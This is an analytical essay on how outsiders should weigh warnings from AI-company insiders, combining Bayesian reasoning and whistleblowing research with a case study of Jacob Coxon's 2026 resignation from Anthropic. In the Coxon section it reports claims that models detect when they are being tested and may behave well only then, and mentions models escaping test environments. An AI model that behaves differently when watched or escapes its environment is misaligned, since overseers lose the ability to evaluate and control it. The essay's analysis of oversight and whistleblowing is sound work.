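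Specific details make a claim more credible if someone could refute them. Kokotajlo's Bing claim named a company, a country, a year and the board that should have given approval, and each detail gave Microsoft a chance to prove him wrong. Someone inventing a story has reason to leave such details out. A statement that a company's safety culture is broken is much harder to disprove. The same standard applies to employers, so outsiders should give very little weight to OpenAI's vague charge against the three researchers it dismissed.

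Detail makes a claim more credible, though, only if the people who know the truth are free to contradict it, and NDAs may stop an insider's colleagues from doing so. A bare denial from the company is weak evidence too, because a company would probably deny a damaging claim whether or not it was true. An admission is much stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to falsely confirm something damaging. Meta's confirmation that its leaked chatbot policy was genuine therefore left little doubt that it was.

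Agreement between speakers can be the strongest evidence, because the ratios of independent reports multiply. Two reports with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 25. The ratios multiply only if one person's report does not make the other's more likely for reasons unrelated to the truth. Two engineers who separately watched a test fail can corroborate each other. If both relied on the same memo, they may both be wrong for the same reason, and the second report adds almost nothing. A newspaper's "eight people familiar with the matter" could be eight witnesses, or one witness and seven colleagues who heard the story from that person.

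### One speaker among a thousand

An example with invented numbers shows how much the number of people who speak out matters. Suppose that 1,000 people at a company know enough to recognise a particular danger, and that each decides independently whether to speak out. Each has a 0.5% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it is not, since a few people will always be mistaken or malicious. On average, five people speak out if the danger is real and one does if it is not.

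Suppose first that an outsider learns only that at least one person in a group of 1,000 spoke. If each person independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of speaking when the danger is real and a 0.1 per cent chance when it is not, the probability that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 0.993, if the danger is real, and 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.632, if it is not. The first probability is only about 1.6 times the second, because somebody in so large a group will probably speak whether or not the danger is real. A listener who initially put the chance of danger at 20 per cent should therefore raise it to only about 28 per cent.

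An outsider who knows exactly how many people spoke can do better. If the number is k, the ratio is

(0.005 / 0.001)^k × (0.995 / 0.999)^(1000 − k)

The first part comes from the speakers, each of whom multiplies the ratio by 5. The second comes from the people who stayed silent. Each of them lowers the ratio by only 0.4 per cent, but 999 of them together multiply it by about 0.018. With exactly one speaker, the ratio is therefore about 0.09, which is fairly strong evidence against the danger, and the listener who began at 20 per cent should fall to about 2 per cent. With exactly five speakers, the ratio is about 58, and the same listener should rise to about 94 per cent. The evidence supports the danger only if at least three people speak, since the ratio is 0.46 with two speakers and 2.3 with three.

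This argument for ignoring anyone who speaks alone depends on knowing that the other 999 kept quiet, which the public seldom knows. People hear one name, but others may have complained to a manager or a regulator, or spoken anonymously to a reporter. Most of the insiders AIWI studied had gone to their employer first, so even the people who end up in the news have often complained some time earlier without outsiders knowing.

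The calculation also depends on how many people could have known. If only ten had seen the test results, the ratio for a single speaker would be about 4.8, because the silence of the other nine is very weak evidence. The number who know may be much closer to ten than to the company's whole staff when the claim is about one model's test results, but it is much larger when the claim is that AI in general is dangerous, so colleagues' silence or disagreement should count for more in that case.

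### Fear and imitation

The example assumes that staff speak freely and independently, and at a real company they may do neither. The table below gives the likelihood ratio for different numbers of speakers under three assumptions about fear. In the second column, nobody is afraid. In the third, fear of dismissal makes everyone ten times less likely to speak, whether or not the danger is real. In the fourth, staff are afraid only if the danger is real, and fear cuts their chance of speaking from 0.005 to 0.001.

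| People who speak | No fear | Equal fear in both cases | Fear only if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 84 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 2,100 | 1 |

When only one employee reports a danger, that can be evidence for or against the danger, depending on how afraid the staff are. If nobody is afraid, it is evidence against, because others would probably have spoken up too if the danger were real. If everybody is afraid, most would stay silent either way, so their silence hardly counts and the one report is evidence for the danger. An outsider who doesn't know how frightened the staff are can't tell which case applies. People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Most people who see wrongdoing at work don't report it, often because they think nobody would act (Miceli, Near and Dworkin, 2009, *A Word to the Wise*).

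The fourth column is the most troubling because a company with something to hide has more reason to intimidate its staff, and enough intimidation makes the number of speakers worthless as evidence. If fear cut the figure further, to 0.0005, silence would become weak evidence of danger, with a ratio of about 1.6. Treating silence as evidence of danger, as people who believe in conspiracies often do, is valid only if there is separate evidence that a guilty company would frighten its staff more than an innocent one.

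Imitation causes a different problem. Suppose the 1,000 staff consist of 200 groups of five close colleagues, and the members of each group either all speak or all stay silent. Each person's chance of speaking is the same as before. But if five people from one group now speak, the ratio is about 2.25 instead of 58, because they made a single decision. The 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter acted together, so they shouldn't be counted as 13 independent reports. This isn't a criticism of them, since a joint letter gives frightened people some protection, and some of the signatories might otherwise have said nothing.

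People can also copy each other's silence. An employee who expects a braver colleague to speak up may leave it to them, and if everyone reasons this way, no more than about one person will ever report the danger.

### Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of threats

The table treats fear as a fixed number, but an employer chooses how much to threaten, and its choice depends on what the authorities do with complaints. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel worked out the consequences in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model is a game between a "principal" who can intervene, an "agent" who may misbehave and a "monitor" who sees what the agent does. Here these would be a regulator, a company and an employee. They move in this order:

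1. The regulator commits to a policy, which is how often it will intervene after a complaint and how often it will intervene without one.
2. The company decides whether to misbehave, and may threaten to punish the employee if the regulator intervenes.
3. The employee complains or stays silent. The regulator has no way to verify the message.
4. The regulator intervenes or doesn't, at the rates it promised. The company sees any intervention but not the message, and carries out its threat if it made one.

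A policy of intervening after every complaint, and never otherwise, fails badly because any intervention would reveal to the company that the employee had talked. The company can therefore threaten a punishment harsh enough to keep the employee quiet. The regulator then never intervenes, and the company never has to carry out the threat. Because employees stay silent at honest and dishonest companies alike, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the regulator no evidence about which kind of company it is dealing with. A fall in complaints might mean that conduct has improved, or that companies have become better at frightening people.

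The regulator can remedy this by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained and sometimes not intervening when somebody has. An intervention is then no longer proof that the employee complained. Intimidation also becomes more of a burden on the company, which must carry out its threats even after interventions that no complaint caused.

Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that an intervention costs a misbehaving company 10 units, and that punishing an employee harshly enough to deter complaints costs it another 5, in lawsuits and lost talent. If the company silences the employee, it loses 15 whenever the regulator intervenes without a complaint. If it makes no threat and the employee complains, it loses 10 whenever the regulator intervenes. Silencing the employee is therefore not worthwhile if the regulator intervenes less than 1.5 times as often after a complaint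 as without one. If the regulator intervenes at 40 per cent of companies without a complaint, it should intervene at fewer than 60 per cent of those with one.

A regulator should not react too sharply to a single report. If each complaint is decisive, the companies with the most to hide will have the strongest reason to prevent complaints, and the regulator will hear nothing from those it most needs to know about.

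The regulator can use the same arithmetic to learn whether its policy works. In the example, the company's decision to threaten depends only on the ratio between the two rates of intervention. If the regulator raises both rates in proportion, the incentive to threaten stays the same, so a change in the number of complaints reflects a change in conduct. More generally, Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can evaluate a policy from reports it cannot verify, even when it knows little about the people involved, as long as it accounts for how the policy affects what people report.

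#### How far the model fits AI companies

Many of the best-known AI disclosures differ from the model because the speaker went public. Blurring protects someone who complains in confidence to a regulator, but not an employee who resigns under their own name. The public and the press, who received most of these disclosures, also can't inspect a company.

In the model, the employee also knows the truth, but people inside AI companies disagree about how dangerous their own AI systems are. The company in the model makes its threat deliberately, to hide something, whereas the contracts and hard-to-sell shares that keep AI staff quiet apply to everyone, even at a company with nothing to hide. Silence may therefore be uninformative even if no executive has ever threatened anybody.

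The model assumes that only one employee could have complained, so the company knows whom to punish. At an AI company, more people would usually know about a problem, which should make it harder to tell who complained. But a leak investigation can quickly narrow the suspects to known critics.

The most serious objection to the policy is that the regulator must sometimes ignore a true complaint. That may be tolerable for petty corruption, but it is hard to accept if the complaint is that a model is about to escape human control. The regulator can achieve the same ratio by following up every complaint and also inspecting many of the companies that nobody has complained about. With the numbers above, it would have to inspect just over two-thirds of them. This would be far too expensive for an agency with 10,000 factories to watch, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. External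 evaluators who worked inside a company all the time could similarly protect whistleblowers, because a request to see a test log would not show that anyone had tipped them off.

#### Several accusers

Having more potential accusers doesn't always make accusations more informative. Pei and Strulovici's *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019) models a powerful person who may abuse several people, each of whom can then report abuse. If the punishment is very large compared with the benefit of the crime, an offender who has abused one person has a strong reason not to risk abusing a second. A victim can therefore expect that the others probably have nothing to report. This discourages the victim from reporting, because each person is more willing to report if others do too. Someone who was not abused has more reason to expect other reports, and might add one out of dislike for the accused.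 In the extreme case, the reports carry almost no information and crime is common. One remedy the paper proposes is a smaller punishment. Their *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) reaches a similar result for witnesses who risk retaliation, when a court adds accusations together to decide whether the accused committed at least one unspecified offence.

AI insiders are usually in a different position because several of them can see the same practice. If one safety researcher knows that the company cut its testing short, others on the team probably know too, and all of them are more likely to speak if the claim is true. The model fits better when several people accuse an executive of separate acts, such as punishing each of them for raising concerns.

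### What makes whistleblowing effective

A company may carry on as before even if outsiders believe a report about it. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Near and Miceli complained that research on what makes whistleblowers succeed was "woefully absent". They thought it inappropriate to encourage people to blow the whistle without knowing what improves their chances. They count a disclosure as effective if the organisation stops the wrongdoing within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure.

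In their account, success depends on the whistleblower, the person who receives the complaint, the accused, the wrongdoing and the organisation. The people involved matter mainly because of their credibility and power. A researcher whom the company can't easily replace has a better chance than a new recruit, and a complaint has a better chance if it goes to someone with authority over the accused rather than to a sympathetic colleague. Anonymity protects the whistleblower but makes the complaint less credible and harder to follow up. The organisation is more likely to stop the wrongdoing if the evidence is convincing and the practice is plainly illegal, and less likely if it depends on the practice.

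Near and Miceli offered these as propositions for other researchers to test. If they are right, insiders with the most alarming concerns about AI are the least likely to succeed. Shane Jones complained that Microsoft's image generator made violent pictures, and Microsoft could fix the product without giving up much. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risk that AI will kill everyone, is objecting to the company's main business. Such a person also has much weaker evidence, and the company may not be breaking any law.

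Legal protection may do little to make organisations respond well to a complaint. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (1993), by Near, Miceli and the legal scholar Terry Dworkin, compared US states with and without whistleblower statutes, among other evidence. The statutes seemed to make little difference to how organisations responded. Procedures that organisations had designed for themselves did more, both for the whistleblowers and for the organisations. But an organisation that designs a good procedure probably already wants to hear complaints, so it's unclear how much the procedure itself helped.

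### How much motive should matter

Credibility depends partly on why people think the whistleblower spoke. Near and Miceli noted in 1985 that an organisation can dismiss a complaint as "sour grapes", and experiments suggest that some audiences will accept this. In *Stakeholders’ Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022), members of university fraternities and sororities and a separate group of alumni judged whistleblowers whose motives were either altruistic or selfish. The fraternity and sorority members found the altruistic ones more credible, likeable and legitimate. Both groups also found whistleblowers more credible if they had taken no part in the wrongdoing. That preference is understandable but may be a mistake, because people who took part often know the most, and they incriminate themselves by speaking, which few would do to tell a false story.

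People also judge whistleblowers by where they take the complaint. In one experiment, 742 members of a German online panel read about a doctor who learned that a colleague was billing a health insurer for services that patients never received. Participants rated the doctor's moral character at 4.07 on a six-point scale if the doctor told the hospital's compliance department, 3.87 if the doctor told the authorities and 2.83 if the doctor told a newspaper. Staying silent scored only slightly lower, at 2.64. Participants who thought the doctor "wanted to do the right thing" gave much higher ratings (a correlation of 0.78). Every version of the story stated the false billing as fact, yet participants thought worse of the doctor who went to the newspaper. This suggests that dislike of a whistleblower is a poor guide to whether the accusation is right.

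Outsiders also can't infer much about someone's character from the decision to speak. *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2025) measured six broad personality traits, including honesty and humility, in 724 people. A week later, the participants were asked to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was discharging patients too early. The six traits together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in who chose to report it. Even people's judgments of how wrong the practice was correlated only weakly (0.20) with whether they would report it. These decisions were imaginary and put nobody's job at risk, so the results may not carry over to a real company. Still, they don't support the idea that whistleblowers are a distinct type of person, whether heroes or troublemakers. Fischer and Gollwitzer also point out that the usual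 definition of whistleblowing doesn't require a good motive, so someone who exposes real wrongdoing out of spite is still a whistleblower.

Bayes' rule shows how a bad motive should affect a listener's belief. Suppose an employee with no grudge would report a skipped safety test with probability 0.5 if the company skipped it and 0.05 if it didn't. The report is then 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An employee who wants to hurt the company is more likely to speak in both cases, say with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, so the ratio falls to 2. It is therefore reasonable to trust the second employee less, but the report still counts slightly in favour of the claim, because even a vengeful employee would rather make a true accusation than a false one that the company might disprove. The report would count against the claim only if the motive made the employee more likely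 to speak when the claim was false than when it was true.

Outsiders should also ask when the grudge began. An employee may be bitter because the company ignored their warning and then punished them for it, in which case the bitterness can't have motivated the warning. The employer may have a motive too, since a company facing a lawsuit or about to sell shares has plenty of reason to deny a true report.

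A whistleblower's motive matters much less once somebody can check the claim. If an inspector opens the test logs and finds that the company skipped the test, it makes no difference whether the whistleblower was hoping to ruin a former boss. The whistleblower's trustworthiness mattered only while nobody could see the logs. Motive can still matter if the whistleblower supplied the evidence, because someone with a grudge may have forged a document or left out others that explain it. The inspector should therefore get the logs directly from the company's systems and read the entries before and after the ones the whistleblower pointed to.

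## A warning without documents: the Coxon resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he gave a warning but published no logs, test results, emails or internal policies to support it. He also did not accuse the company of breaking any particular rule. His warning still reached far more people than earlier resignations from AI companies had, and his supporters and critics spent the following weeks arguing about whether to trust him.

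### The posts and the hearing

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger of a rogue AI, while at school in Oxford, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he went on to Cambridge, spent some years in a London intellectual community known as the "rationalists" and briefly traded commodities. He joined OpenAI in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He worked there on GPT-4o, among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026.

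At both companies he did research on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, so he had less first-hand knowledge of the safeguards than safety staff would. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher".

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. In the first he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve itself. That post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for a similar announcement by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that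 safety had come second to products, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma in February 2026.

Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference. Most Americans had turned against new data centres that spring, so Coxon's audience already disliked the industry. When Wired asked him, Coxon also credited the timing, but he pointed to recent cases of models escaping from test environments. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing.

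On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, among the company representatives due to appear at the same hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to come after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

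Coxon told the council that developers do not know how to prevent AI systems from forming their own goals, and lack the safeguards to stop the systems from acting on them. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* also quotes him as saying that, on the current path, it is "more likely than not that humanity loses control of these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. He asked for some kind of slowdown at the most advanced companies to give computer scientists time to catch up.

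### What he claimed

Coxon said very little about the companies' conduct. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgment that someone could reject while accepting every fact he gave. His statement that the companies are racing towards self-improving AI is closer to a factual claim. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to confirming it in an essay that raised concerns about AI improving itself, "including at Anthropic".

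Coxon also told Mills that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anyone with enough access to the models can check that claim. A model that detects a test might behave well only while the test lasts. But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. His complaint was that pressure from the race might later lead the company to skip steps in its oversight.

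Most of the thread was about what other people believe. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* gives nearly all of it in Croatian. Coxon wrote that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told Wired his colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

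In the most serious of these claims, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. This comes close to accusing them of misleading the public, but he named nobody, so nobody in particular could deny it. The claim also fits poorly with his remark to Time that the chief executives' public statements are enough to show why "doomer" is a silly word. Both can be true, because a softened statement may still be alarming, but then the executives have hidden less than the thread suggests.

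His forecasts changed between September and October. In the thread he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power. On extinction, he mainly reported that others thought it *could* happen by the end of the decade. At the hearing he gave his own opinion and a much higher probability, but for losing control of AI. He said extinction could follow, but set no date for it in the remarks that The Korea Times quotes. He did not predict in either statement that AI would probably kill everyone by 2030.

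Coxon also thought American companies could agree to pace their work, and that preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. A decision to enter the "endgame", he wrote, "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". His inside knowledge gives him no special authority on what should be done, and someone who accepts everything he reported about the companies could still oppose a ban, for example because they expect China to ignore it.

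### Objections to the messenger

#### No data

The simplest complaint was that Coxon brought no evidence. *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?*, on cielvoile.fr, presents in French a podcast discussion in which one speaker asks for data, reports or leaked information that the public did not already have, and says that Coxon offered only vague impressions. Coxon more or less agrees, and has acknowledged that he revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

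It is fair to complain that Coxon brought no documents, but how much that matters depends on the claim. If he had accused Anthropic of faking a safety test, the lack of documents would be a serious weakness. He was mainly reporting beliefs and making forecasts, though, and documents matter much less for those. The lack of documents is not a sign of dishonesty either, since he never claimed to have brought any.

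#### Four months at Anthropic

Critics also said he had barely worked at Anthropic. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, put his time there at less than two months. It relied on the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who had traced a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference to 8 July. The podcast speaker had heard estimates of six weeks to three months. Coxon told Mills he had worked there for four months, which would mean he started around early May.

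Four months is the most credible figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic, because Coxon gave it on the record and Anthropic could use its payroll records to disprove it if it were wrong. A photograph is weak evidence of who employed someone, since it only shows where they were on a certain day. Even a name badge can be out of date, because people often register for conferences months ahead.

The exact figure matters less than the critics thought. Four months is long enough to hear what colleagues say about extinction, and Coxon made no claim about how the company behaves under pressure over several years, which would take longer to learn. He had also spent more than two years at OpenAI, the other company he accused. His first post did make his experience look a little better by giving only the combined total for both companies, "the last three years", but he gave the breakdown the next day.

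#### The scholarship

Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, according to Townhall. Good Ventures is a foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds a great deal of AI safety work and has also invested in Anthropic. It seems unlikely that the scholarship paid for the resignation, because Coxon received it four years earlier and then went to work on making OpenAI's models more capable, which a funder worried about AI would probably not have wanted.

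Coxon's scholarship and his early reading of Bostrom suggest that he took the danger seriously before he had seen inside any AI company. If so, what he saw there may have strengthened his belief but did not create it, which makes his testimony weaker evidence than that of a sceptic who changed their mind after joining.

#### A planned launch

The announcement was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so Coxon must have spoken to the paper beforehand. Within 15 minutes of the first post, three well-known advocates had shared it: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project. The researcher Parker Thayer called this the start of a sophisticated public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI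 company, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been in preparation for a long time.

Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, explains the theory behind such remarks. Public fear leads to regulation, and expensive regulation protects Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder, fund safety groups and also hold stakes in Anthropic, so they might gain twice. (They say they invested in order to steer the company.)

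The theory fits this case badly, though it explains why an AI company might welcome talk of danger in general. Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible by name and suggested that governments might have to stop companies from improving their models, which would hurt the incumbents most. He had also given up his unvested Anthropic shares, although he kept some shares in OpenAI. Some of the alarm also came from Republicans such as Cruz.

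Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then took advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who helped spread the message. As paddo points out, a newspaper embargo is ordinary practice for anyone with an announcement to make. Planning explains some of the thread's reach, but it would bear on Coxon's honesty only if he had denied planning. Later in September, a news site reported that he had denied it.

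### The communications firm

On 24 September Pirate Wires, which covers technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. It cited two people with direct knowledge and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to arrange an interview. According to Asianet Newsable, the firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, and Timnit Gebru, the former Google researcher. Coxon does not appear on the firm's public client list.

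The report was awkward for Coxon because of what he said on Fox News, also on 9 September. When the presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties "as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", Coxon answered, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm responded when Pirate Wires asked for comment. But according to RedState, another conservative site, he told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and that he had afterwards gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

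RedState argues that the distinction fails because Baier asked about the whole affair, not only the days before the posts. Most viewers probably understood the question that way. If the firm was already working for Coxon when he went on air, his answer was at best badly misleading. He had just taken advice from members of the AI safety community, so he should have given a less absolute answer even to the narrower question.

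It is less clear that he lied. An email from the day after the posts does not contradict what he told the Washington Post, and a person whose announcement had just reached tens of millions of people would obviously need someone to handle interview requests. But *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a web forum copy of Pirate Wires' announcement of its story, cites a source who said that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, head of the institute Yudkowsky founded, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If that is right, somebody at the firm knew what was coming, and might have heard it from Coxon or from one of the people he had consulted. The first messages between him and the firm would probably settle the matter.

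This objection bears on Coxon's honesty, and so on claims that rest on his word alone, mainly that executives are more frightened in private than in public. It has almost no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Pirate Wires did not dispute his warnings about that. Coxon also told Mills in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, though a false story that it had would have made headlines and helped his cause. A careful liar might have said the same to avoid a story that Anthropic could disprove, but people running a dishonest campaign don't usually volunteer that their main target has done nothing wrong so far.

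### Who agreed with him

Companies usually dispute an insider's account or say nothing, but several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him within about a day, under their own names and while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

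Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, wrote that such a catastrophe could come in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation itself (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

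Support from OpenAI was more guarded. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the time "calls for extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that companies should slow down. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They differed on what to do. In an essay the day before, Amodei had called for pacing the development of AI, but specified that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

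Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds that its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the two companies, who sounded increasingly "spooked". This suggests the worry extends beyond the few who posted, but we can't tell how far. Axios does not say how it chose those people or how many others were calm, and some of them may have later spoken in public.

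Hubinger's reply did not confirm Coxon's deadline, although some accounts treat it as confirmation. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, then a little over three years away, while Hubinger wrote of the next ten years. Hubinger also could not have been endorsing the forecast that Coxon gave to the New York City Council, which came almost four weeks after his reply. Marks's "next few years" is closer to Coxon's original claim, but Marks attached no probability to it.

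### How independent the agreement is

Whether these people count as independent sources depends on which claim they are supporting. Hubinger is the best witness to his own beliefs, even though he had read Coxon's thread first, and the same goes for Marks and Benton. Their replies leave little doubt that serious people at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described. There is also little doubt that they aren't just saying so to help sell shares, since a marketing department would probably not want the head of alignment to announce that the company has no plan.

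The replies are weaker evidence of how *common* the belief is. All three people do safety research, and those who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to choose that work. They are also more likely to answer a thread like Coxon's than colleagues who found it silly. Marks's remark about senior staff would help if it is right, but senior people may be more worried either because they know more or because some of them helped found Anthropic out of worry about AI.

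In July 2026, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is a better sign of how widely the belief is shared, and its signers can't have been copying Coxon. But someone can want such tools without expecting extinction, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people share the belief. An anonymous survey of all the staff at both companies would show this if most of them answered.

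Lichtenberg raises the possibility that people agreed partly because others already had. In an "information cascade", people see that many others have endorsed a view and adopt it without weighing the evidence themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead described the response to Coxon as a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they already held once it seems safe to do so. Each reply in a preference cascade is evidence of what the speaker already thought, whereas later replies in an information cascade add almost no evidence. "Preference cascade" seems to describe the staff's response better. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that leading researchers had routinely discussed the odds of extinction before the public noticed. But the fact that millions of people shared the posts is not evidence that Coxon was right.

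### Whether agreement supports the forecast

The colleagues' opinions deserve some weight as evidence about the danger itself, because these people work with models that the public has not seen and some have spent years on the problem. But they have mostly read the same arguments, studied the same models and talked to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached their views independently. If several people read Bostrom before they trained a model, their agreement is partly evidence of how persuasive Bostrom is.

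Their estimates also vary widely. Hubinger's is above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo's figure in 2024 was 70 per cent. These forecasts cover different events and periods, but a gap that wide suggests that the forecasters share no method. They do all think the risk is far too high to ignore. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects that view. He said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang earns money from the race that Coxon wants to slow, and does not work at either of the companies that Coxon described.

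Hubinger's most useful sentence was probably the one about having no plan. Someone who runs an alignment team is in an excellent position to know whether it has solved its main problem, though the job does not make anyone good at forecasting the next ten years. The admission supports one step in Coxon's argument, that companies are trying to build something they do not yet know how to control. It leaves other steps open, such as whether superintelligence is close, whether a solution will arrive in time, and whether an AI that people failed to control would kill them. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously and, in the same article, called them "impossible to validate or appraise". That is right about the percentages but too pessimistic about the rest, since an outside expert with enough access could examine how well Anthropic's methods control its current models.

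### Whether he is a whistleblower

Coxon's supporters, his critics and many newspapers have called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the word. In the Hindustan Times profile, he said he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers say to each other in private. The podcast speaker who wanted data also rejects the word, considering it an undeserved compliment because Coxon exposed nothing.

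Near and Miceli's definition does not require a secret document. Coxon easily meets two of its conditions, since he was a former member of the organisation and his audience soon included senators. It is less clear whether he disclosed a practice. It was public knowledge that Anthropic was building more powerful models, but most people did not know how many of the builders thought this might kill them. Coxon could still have told the public something new, even if it was common knowledge in San Francisco offices.

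Coxon counts as a whistleblower if disclosing a serious danger is enough. On Near and Miceli's narrower definition, he counts only if continuing to build the systems he warned about is itself illegitimate. His resignation looks more like a protest that combines "exit" and "voice". The exception is his claim that executives say one thing to the press and another in private, which would have been a familiar kind of whistleblowing if he had given a name, a date and the words used.

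The whistleblower label has done Coxon some harm, because it led people to expect revelations and they felt cheated when none came. paddo suggests that Hubinger's endorsement turned Coxon's resignation into a disclosure. There is some truth to this, since Hubinger, who had not resigned, told the public more than Coxon did about the state of Anthropic's safety research.

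## What documents can and cannot prove

Coxon's critics understandably wanted documents. When an insider says that a company threatened people who were leaving, outsiders have to ask whether the insider is honest, understood what happened and remembers it correctly. Most of those questions no longer matter if the insider produces the threatening letter.

A document also provides details, usually including a date and names, and it predates the dispute. A company can answer a general accusation by saying that it takes safety seriously, but when a reporter sends it a page from its own files, it has to confirm, deny or explain that page.

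A document mainly proves that somebody wrote what it says. Whether the contents were true, who read them and what the company did next are separate questions, and disputes over leaked documents are often about these.

### Haugen's Facebook archive

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, set the pattern for this kind of disclosure in 2021. Before leaving that May, she photographed thousands of pages of internal research and discussion on her computer screen. She gave copies to Jeff Horwitz, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, and filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress received copies too.

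The Journal began publishing in September, about three weeks before Haugen identified herself on television, so readers could at first judge the documents without knowing anything about her. The research was Facebook's own, so the company could hardly dismiss it as the work of hostile outsiders.

### Authenticating a document

A reporter who receives a leaked document usually starts by asking how the person who supplied it got it and whether their job would have let them see it. A junior engineer wouldn't normally have access to the board's minutes, for example, so one who supplied them would need to explain how they got them.

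The file itself may help. Most files carry metadata, which is hidden information such as who created the file and when someone last changed it. If a memo dated March has a creation date in June, it may be a forgery, or somebody may just have saved a new copy. Metadata is easy to alter, and a photograph of a screen, like Haugen's, has only the camera's metadata. So the reporter also checks whether the people named held those jobs at the time and whether the project really had that name. An insider could get all of this right in a forgery, and AI has made a plausible fake memo very cheap. (Metadata can also expose the source, which is a good reason to publish a clean copy and not the original file.)

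A second copy is much better evidence, provided it came from an independent source. If two former employees who have never been in touch produce exit letters with the same clause, it is hard to see how either could have invented it.

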